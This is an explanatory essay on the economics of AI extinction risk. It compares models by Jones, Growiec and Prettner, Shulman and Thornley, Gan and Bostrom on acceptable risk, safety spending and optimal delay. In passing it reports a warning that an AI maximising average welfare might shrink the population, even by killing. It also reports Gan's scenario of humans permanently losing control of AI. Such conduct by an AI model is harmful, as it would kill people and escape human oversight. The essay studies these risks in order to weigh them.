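In the first, society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, Jones assumed that all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount forever. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth g/h times yearly consumption, where g is the yearly growth in consumption and h is the yearly extinction hazard. Here g/h is 10, and a year of life is initially worth 6 times yearly consumption.

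With η at 1, or log utility, the value of a year of life rises very slowly as people get richer. It reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years. For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At a 1% annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving those 40 years is 67%, so this planner accepts a one-in-three risk of ending humanity.

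If η is 2, the value reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. The planner stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. If η is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2%. If the yearly danger is 2% instead of 1%, g/h falls to 5, and none of these planners would turn the AI on. Jones described both danger figures as "completely made up".

The second model does not require an estimate of the yearly danger. Society either adopts AI or does not. If it does, everyone faces a single, immediate risk of death, and survivors enjoy 10% growth for ever instead of 2%. Jones asked how large that risk could be before the gamble stopped being worthwhile. The calculation below sets η at 2.

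1. Welfare t years from now is 7 − e^(−gt). Its weight falls by 2% a year, one point for discounting and one for ordinary deaths.
2. Without AI, total welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325.
3. With AI, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7.
4. The planner accepts a risk q as long as (1 − q) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the limit is 4.9%.

Jones also modeled an AI that halves the death rate and one that immediately delivers infinite consumption. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in each case.

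| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the 2025 talk, Jones summarised the limit for an η of 2 or 3 as "2% or less". That fits an η of 3 but is too low for an η of 2. He also put the acceptable risk for halving mortality at 25%.

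Infinite wealth is worth so little in the lower rows because the welfare from a year of life has a ceiling. With η at 2, the ceiling is 7 and welfare is already 6, so no amount of consumption can improve a year of life by more than a sixth. Ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that gain anyway. Longer life has no such ceiling, and a lower death rate gives people more of the same thing that extinction takes away, which is years of life. That makes a lower death rate much easier to trade against extinction risk.

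A high η weakened the case for cutting emissions, but it supports caution about AI because it implies that people who are already fairly rich gain little from becoming richer. Nordhaus's η of 2.25 would limit the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's second model to about 3.7% if AI brought only growth.

People with different incomes would also choose differently. In the first model with η at 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk. Someone with twice the average would never turn it on. But extinction would kill both of them, so they cannot each have the level of risk they prefer.

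The first model exaggerates the benefit of AI by assuming that consumption does not grow without it. Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024) allowed for 2% growth when the AI is off. This change reduced the best running time for the AI from 37 years to 15 in the case it affected most.

### Why another planner accepts so much less

The 0.28% limit in *The Economics of p(doom)* is about 17 times stricter than Jones's 4.9%, even though Growiec and Prettner assumed 30% growth and set η at 1.5. Both assumptions should make their planner more willing to accept risk than Jones's planner with η at 2.

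Most of the gap comes from the level of consumption at which Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero, which is just enough to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year, which could not keep anyone alive.

The table keeps their other baseline assumptions, including a δ of 3%, and changes only the zero point.

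| Today's consumption, as a multiple of the zero point | Value of a year of life, in years' consumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 16% |
| 100 | 18 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 61 | 1.9% |
| 47,000 | 432 | 0.28% |

The first row uses the same value of life as Jones, but the acceptable risk is more than 50 times the published figure. In the last row, 40 years of life are worth about 17,000 years' consumption, compared with Weitzman's figure of 1,000 for a whole society.

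The value of a statistical life reflects small risks to individuals and may be a poor guide to how much risk a whole species should take, so it does not establish 16% as the correct limit. Someone could defend a much stricter limit on those grounds, but they would have to argue from how bad extinction is, because ordinary risk aversion alone does not lead to the 0.28% figure.

The zero point also exaggerates how much η matters. In Growiec and Prettner's tables, the acceptable risk at 30% growth falls from 45% to about one in 87,000 as η rises from 1 to 2. If a year of life is always worth six years' consumption, the same rise in η lowers the acceptable risk from 59% to 8%, which is still a large drop. Growiec and Prettner worried that the people who make the decision, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, may be unusually willing to gamble.

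### Is it a loss if people never come to exist?

Both of these planners count people who have not been born. The climate economists did too, but this was fairly harmless for them because DICE takes the number of people in each future year as given. The same number are alive in 2200 whatever happens to emissions, and the policy affects only how well off they are. Extinction would prevent those people from existing, so the answer can depend on whether they count at all.

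On the total view, which economists often call Benthamite, the value of an outcome is the summed welfare of everyone who ever lives, so a good life that never begins is a loss. Derek Parfit defended the importance of this loss in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. He expected most people to think the reverse.

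The total view implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many philosophers reject the total view because of it.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". A couple who decide against having a child do not wrong the child they might have had. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people it killed, but it would not deprive anybody of a life in 2200.

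A strict version of this view is hard to maintain. Climate policy affects where people work and whom they meet, so after a century or so almost everyone alive would owe their existence to the policy chosen. If their lives were worth living, a ruined climate would not be worse for them, since they would not otherwise have existed. Few people accept that ruining the climate is therefore harmless. Most also think it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer, which is difficult to explain if creating people is always neutral.

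John Broome raised a logical problem for the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. If "neither better nor worse" means equally good, then adding her with a good life and adding her with an even better life are both as good as not adding her, so they must be as good as each other. But the second is clearly better. A defender can answer that the worlds with and without her are not comparable, but then it becomes hard to say how much her absence should count against anything else.

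Average views avoid the repugnant conclusion, but how bad they make extinction depends on which average they use. Growiec and Prettner mostly use the average welfare of people alive in each year, added up over time. With a constant population, this gives the same loss from extinction as the total view. They warn that a powerful AI following this rule might try to keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing. If the average instead covers everyone who has ever lived, losing future generations is bad only if their lives would have been better than the average so far.

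A critical-level view, another compromise, counts a new life as a gain only if its welfare exceeds some threshold above zero. If the threshold were half of today's average welfare, the loss from missing future generations would be half as large as on the total view. Setting the zero point is therefore a moral choice as well as a measurement problem.

### Why a low δ does not settle it

The rate δ weights welfare by its date but doesn't determine whose welfare to count. If people who never exist lose nothing, their loss is zero at every discount rate.

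If δ is 0.1% and everyone counts, including future people, the loss from immediate extinction is 1,000 years of present welfare. If only people alive today count, and they have 40 years left on average, the loss is about 38 years. Lowering δ from 3% to 0.1% makes the first figure 30 times larger but only about doubles the second. Someone can therefore fully agree with Stern about time preference and still think the loss from extinction is mostly the deaths of people now alive.

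Jones found that giving the future more weight, by lowering the discount rate, can make the gamble more attractive. In the model with infinite consumption and η at 2, a lower rate reduced the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI did nothing for health, but raised it from 30% to 91% when AI halved the death rate. Births in that model continue at the same rate per person, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner risks everyone now alive partly for the sake of the extra people.

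To separate the two questions, we can hold η at 2 and δ at 0.1% in Jones's second model and vary only whose welfare counts. AI again raises growth from 2% to 10%. Without AI, 1% of people die each year and births replace them.

| Whose welfare counts | Acceptable risk for growth alone | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 3.7% | 48% |
| Everyone, with a constant population | 0.5% | 0.5% |
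| Everyone, with the same number of births each year | 0.5% | 46% |

In the second row, halving the death rate makes no difference. If the population stays constant, each extra year for an old person replaces a year for someone new, and a planner who only adds up welfare doesn't care who gets the year. This is a rather cold way to think about death, and many supporters of the total view would want to count death itself as an additional loss. In the last row, people live longer without displacing anyone, and the population eventually doubles.

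All three rows use Stern's δ, but the acceptable risk still varies by a factor of almost 100, depending on whether unborn people count and what happens to the number of births.

A reader in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objected that the paper ignored digital people and the vast future that extinction would prevent. Including them could strengthen the case for caution, but it could also weaken it, because success is worth more too if AI makes an enormous digital population possible. In Houlden's version of the first model, a planner who counts everyone never loses by running the AI for another year if it makes the population's yearly growth rate at least as high as the yearly risk of extinction.

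Another limit Jones acknowledged is that his planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and a planner who shared that view would accept less risk. On the total view, it is worse if the survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild. On a view that counts only people alive now, the two cases have the same expected number of deaths.

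### The cost of waiting

The high limits in these tables apply to a choice between taking the gamble now and never taking it. Someone who would accept a 46% risk on those terms might still prefer to wait for safer technology. Jones noted that it may be best to delay AI until people can no longer reduce the risk, and that his calculations would apply at that point.

While AI is delayed, people go without its benefits. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI could halve the death rate, a year's delay would deprive many of them of the chance of a longer life. Critics of AI safety measures are right to include this loss, and a fair appraisal has to weigh it against the risk that waiting removes.

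The same model can be used to calculate how far a year's delay must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Suppose AI would halve the death rate but carries a 1% risk of extinction if society adopts it today. If only people alive now count, the delay must lower the risk to 0.44% or less. If everyone counts, lowering it to 0.99% is enough when the population stays constant, but it must fall to 0.95% when the number of births each year stays constant.

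The third planner, who would accept a risk of up to 46% if the choice were now or never, would also wait a year to cut a 1% risk by a twentieth. The benefits of AI can justify a large gamble when there is no alternative without justifying haste when a safer version might be available soon.

Houlden also examined a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from running AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases, the delay reduced welfare slightly more than the added safety raised it. The pause raised welfare overall only when η was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. The losses were around 0.4% of discounted welfare, while the gains reached 3.3%. He warned against taking the figures literally.

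Research during a pause might achieve much more than this, or nothing at all. The harm from waiting is also uncertain, since new treatments take years to test and less dangerous AI systems might provide some of them anyway. That harm would vary with age, because a healthy child could lose very little by waiting ten years for better medicine, while many people in their eighties would die before it arrived.

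## Does the case for reducing AI risk need future generations at all?

In the climate dispute, the weight given to unborn people decided the policy because they would suffer most of the harm. A catastrophe that killed everyone in the 2030s would prevent later generations from living, but it would also kill about 8 billion people, most of them alive now. Those deaths alone might justify paying to prevent it.

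Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case does not need future generations. They think the longtermist case is a poor guide for democratic governments for two reasons. Many voters reject the idea that it would be an enormous loss if future people never existed, and anyone who accepts it seems committed to extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley instead apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

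### An ordinary cost-benefit test

The test needs a value of a statistical life. Economists estimate this by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by observing what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average.

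Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They put its cost at less than $400 billion and assume it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine.
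2. The package therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Counting only them leaves $517 billion.

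The package passes the cost-benefit test even though most of these assumptions are unfavorable to it. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. If a life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

A 7% discount rate, which is above even the 6% in Weitzman's "trio of twos", only halves the benefit over ten years, whereas over a century it would divide the benefit by almost 870.

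Most of the total would be spent on pandemics, so it is less relevant to AI than it seems. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. On the same assumptions, and counting only living Americans, that spending would cover its cost if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about one in 52,000. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century, or roughly 1% a decade, so the $10 billion would have to remove only about 1/540 of the decade's risk.

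An earlier version of their reasoning appears in *Catastrophe*, a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Posner valued a life at $50,000 and put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. That implies 12 billion lives, about twice the world's population at the time, so the total seems to include some people not yet born. American agencies now value a life at $10 million, 200 times Posner's figure. Even so, by his figures, lowering the probability of extinction by one in 1,000 would be worth $600 billion.

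According to Shulman and Thornley, people alive today do not already pay for prevention, even if it would be worth far more to them than it costs, because a person who works for a safer world bears much of the cost and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Countries face the same problem. On the cautious figures above, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

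### How Jones gets to 15.8% of GDP

Jones starts from Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. People cut back their economic activity to avoid it, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so similar spending might be reasonable. Jones admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The comparison is also weak because the 0.3% died despite the precautions. The benefit of the lost output was the deaths that people avoided, and that number could have been much larger or smaller.

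His second argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is ten or twenty years away, people could spread the payment by giving up 5 to 10% of their income each year. That price assumes the whole risk is removed, so the next step is to estimate how much of the risk spending can remove.

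In Jones's model, a typical American has an income y and spends x of it on safety. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years, and kills everyone with probability p(x). She chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × βV

where u is her welfare from consumption now, V is the welfare of the rest of her life, and β discounts it. At the best level of spending,

u′(y − x) = −p′(x) × βV

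The left side is the welfare she loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the extra chance of survival which that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. For the risk itself Jones uses

p(x) = p₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−ax))

so p₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share that spending could ever remove, and a measures how quickly spending removes it.

Jones's baseline sets the total risk (p₀) at 1%, the share of it that spending can remove (φ) at half, and the time before the danger arrives (T) at ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. Jones values a life at $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. That falls to about 120 years once he allows for the ten years before the danger and discounts at 1% a year. He sets η at 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

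With these values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the published result changes when Jones alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
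| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

In the last row, Jones adds a future generation as large as the present population. He assumes each newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so adding this generation triples what is at stake.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2% and varying how much of it could be removed, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the date. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4% and cut the share of runs with no spending to 15%.

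The best budget is zero when even the first dollar lowers welfare by more than it is expected to save. This can happen because the risk is tiny, because little of it can be removed, or because spending removes it too slowly. In Jones's approximation, the best budget is zero if the effectiveness of spending multiplied by the value of the removable risk is below 1. His baseline gives 3, so if spending were a fifth as effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

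### A missing factor of ten

The published shares of GDP are too high if a life is worth $10 million, the value Jones himself uses. With GDP at about $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years costs each American roughly $134,000. The programme lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. That is about a quarter of the cost, so the programme fails the value-of-life test that motivated it.

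The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The equation measures spending in units of a ten-year period's whole income, but it enters the value of life as 120, counting years of consumption, when it should be 12, counting ten-year periods. With both in the same units, the first dollar of safety spending buys about 42 cents of benefit at the baseline, and the best amount to spend is zero.

The next table shows the results of solving Jones's model again with matching units. The calculations keep his other baseline assumptions, including his simplification that GDP equals consumption, and vary the risk and the cost of halving the part of it that can be removed.

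| Risk without spending | Cost of removing half the removable risk | Best yearly share, living people only | Best yearly share, with one future generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A year's GDP | 0 | 2.7% |
| 1% | A tenth of a year's GDP | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 5% | A year's GDP | 8.3% | 20% |
| 5% | A tenth of a year's GDP | 4.3% | 5.8% |

In the first row, spending is justified only if future people are counted, while in the other rows counting them just raises the amount. With a risk of 5%, the median answer to one version of the AI researchers' survey question, people alive today have reason to spend heavily for their own sake, even if spending works as poorly as Jones assumes. If it works ten times better, they need to spend less, because a smaller budget removes most of the risk.

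A rough calculation with Jones's ranges suggests that the correction also lowers the share of simulation runs in which living people's interests justify some spending, from 67% in the published version to about 15%.

In slides from August 2025, Jones made the more modest claim that spending $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. Over a decade that is about $3,000 per American, and the spending breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.04 percentage points. This is plausible, but it requires the spending to be about four times as effective as in the baseline. His remark to Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" could still be true.

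### How much safety does money buy?

Jones assumes that spending about $31 trillion, a year of American GDP, would lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would lower a wider set of risks by 0.1 percentage points, so each dollar would reduce risk about 30 times as much. Neither reduction was measured. Shulman and Thornley base theirs on the judgment that, of all the ways the world might be given present evidence, their package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000.

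Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk. Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and safety research. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. In the main scenario, the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, have judged.

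In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan estimates how much moving computing power from customers to safety research would reduce the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during 18 months of very rapid progress. If that chance is 75% at full speed, moving computing power, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%, and customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%.

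For anyone who believes the first scenario and expects loss of control to be fatal, the 24-point cut in risk is worth $2.4 million to each living American, and counting future generations would not change the decision. But the result depends on the forecasters' judgements about the danger and the research, so it is better evidence about how such a policy might work than about how much it would achieve.

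Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praised Jones for tackling the question but doubted that safety spending can be separated from AI development. Most proposed safety measures would also change how fast AI advances, so any benefits they delay must be counted against them. He also noted that people will learn about the danger as they adopt the technology, whereas the planner in Jones's model chooses a budget once. A planner who can learn may want to spend early on tests and keep larger sums in reserve.

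Lashkari also questioned the risk estimates, quoting critics who thought that the best-known survey of AI researchers reflected its organisers' worries. One response to unreliable probabilities is to plan for the highest one that seems credible, which would usually raise spending. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. An analyst who doubts this can enter a lower p₀. At the baseline effectiveness, the benefits to people alive today do not justify spending if the risk is below about 2.4%.

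### From small personal risks to everyone's death

The $10 million value of a statistical life comes from choices about risks of around one in 10,000, and nobody would accept certain death for that sum. Multiplying it by the American population gives about $3,400 trillion, more than 100 times the country's yearly output. No one could pay that much, so the total makes sense only for pricing small changes in risk.

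Even for a 1% risk, simple multiplication implies that people would give up 1.8 years' consumption to remove the risk at once, which is impossible within a year. Weitzman's formula, which accounts for each further sacrifice being harder to bear, gave 64% of a year's consumption. Spreading the cost over a decade removes most of the difference between the two estimates.

Lashkari asked whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for her own flat expects her children and friends elsewhere to survive even if she dies. She might pay much more to prevent an event that would kill them as well, and still more to save her country, her language or the projects she has worked on. The usual estimates leave out these additional amounts, as well as catastrophes in which people live on under a permanent tyranny.

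Medical researchers often use lower values of life, stated as a threshold price for one extra year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 a year their package is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At the older threshold of $50,000, it would fail a cost-benefit test if it cut the risk by 0.1 points but pass easily if it cut the risk by 0.5. A poorer country would also use a lower value, since its people have less money to spend on safety. The choice of value matters for a package near the break-even point, but much less for the $10 billion spent on AI, which would pass at either threshold.

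### People who would gain from faster AI

All these calculations assume that people pay for safety only with money, but slower AI could also shorten their lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines this possibility, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation.

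The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction, p, below 97.1%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33.3%.

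The 97% figure shows how much the result depends on the assumed benefit, but it is a poor guide to how much risk to accept. Few people would take a gamble with a 3% chance of survival, however long the survivors lived. Comparing building superintelligence now with never building it also leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer, which Bostrom considers next. The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

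| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |

The yearly fall is a proportion of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%.

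The undiscounted figures follow from a simple rule. If people die at rate m while they wait, and safety work lowers the risk at rate k, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about m/(k + m). With 40 years of life left, m is 2.5% a year. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, k is about 10.5%, so people should launch when the risk reaches roughly 19%. If it removes half each year, they should wait until the risk is a little over 3%.

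If AI only lengthens life, a high discount rate weakens the case for hurrying to develop it, because the extra centuries of life are far off. A high rate therefore favors caution, the opposite of its effect in the climate dispute. Bostrom finds that this can reverse if AI would also make life much better, since an impatient person wants the improvement soon.

His more detailed models divide the work into stages. He expects safety research to progress fastest once people can study the finished system, so in many cases the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide use. If the developers can test the system during the pause, they should launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. This requires a developer willing to stop when a test goes badly.

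Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would bring the launch forward, because the old and the sick lose most by waiting. Evidence on how much people value extra income also supports an earlier launch. Lashkari noted that the value people place on safety rises with their income more slowly than Jones's η of 2 implies, and that the data fit an η between 0.3 and 0.8. With an η that low, people who are already comfortable gain more from growth and should accept more danger to get it.

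*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had already found that humanity could rationally accept an extinction risk of a few per cent, and that selfish decision-makers should accept more. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, called the accelerationism he saw in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration even though its calculations leave out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was isolating one part of a complicated ethical question and did not endorse it as the whole.

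The paper makes no policy recommendation and warns that a badly run pause could push AI work into secrecy or into military control. Its weakest assumption is probably that a treatment for ageing depends on superintelligence. If the treatment comes from narrower AI systems or ordinary research, people can reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. Jones suggested concentrating on narrow AI for medicine, which could give people alive today much of what they want from superintelligence at far less risk.

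### Where future people matter again

The interests of the living can justify large sacrifices, but only up to a limit. The table shows the largest share of consumption worth giving up every year for ten years if doing so would remove the whole risk of extinction at the end of the decade. It uses Jones's value of life and an η of 2. The last two columns count everyone who would ever live, assuming a constant population and the values of δ from the earlier break-even table.

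| Risk removed | Living people only | Everyone, δ = 3% | Everyone, δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 63% |
| 1% | 11% | 10% | 82% |
| 5% | 38% | 36% | 96% |

A planner who counts everyone but discounts at 3% would pay about as much as one who counts only the living and discounts at 1%. Counting future people changes the answer only if δ is also low. Real programmes remove only part of a risk. For a programme that would remove a fifth of a 1% risk, the most a planner should pay is about 2.4% of consumption a year if only the living count, and 47% with Stern's δ. Benefits to the living are therefore enough to justify such a programme if it costs less than 2.4%, but a more expensive one needs a strong argument about future generations.

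For delays, counting only the living and counting everyone give different answers sooner. Suppose the risk from launching is 20%, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and life would be twice as good after a successful launch. On Bostrom's other assumptions, and without discounting, the best wait for the living is about six months, until the risk is 19%. If we instead count everyone, hold the population constant, and assume other dangers threaten extinction at Stern's 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 36 years, until the risk has fallen to 0.5%. The second wait is longer because new births make up for ordinary deaths in that calculation but not in the first.

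Bostrom has analyzed delay both with and without counting future people. In 2003, he defended a ten-million-year delay on the assumption that all future people count. In 2026, counting only existing people, he found that many risks of 5% or less did not justify even a month's delay.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should stop at what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, and that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy devoted to the far future. They argue that the best measures against risks from AI and pandemics already pass this test, and that each further measure has less risk left to remove. If one measure halves the chance that an engineered virus escapes and another halves the chance that an escaped virus ends humanity, the second reduces the risk by only half as much once the first is in place. Their argument is reasonable for spending, though they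 don't estimate how much risk would remain. It is less convincing for long pauses in AI development, because people alive today and future generations may want quite different things.

Shulman and Thornley make one exception, for refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge would save few people alive today, so it fails the ordinary test. But living voters may care about humanity's survival for its own sake, and Shulman and Thornley would count what those voters are willing to pay for it. In a survey the two cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and 50% did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.
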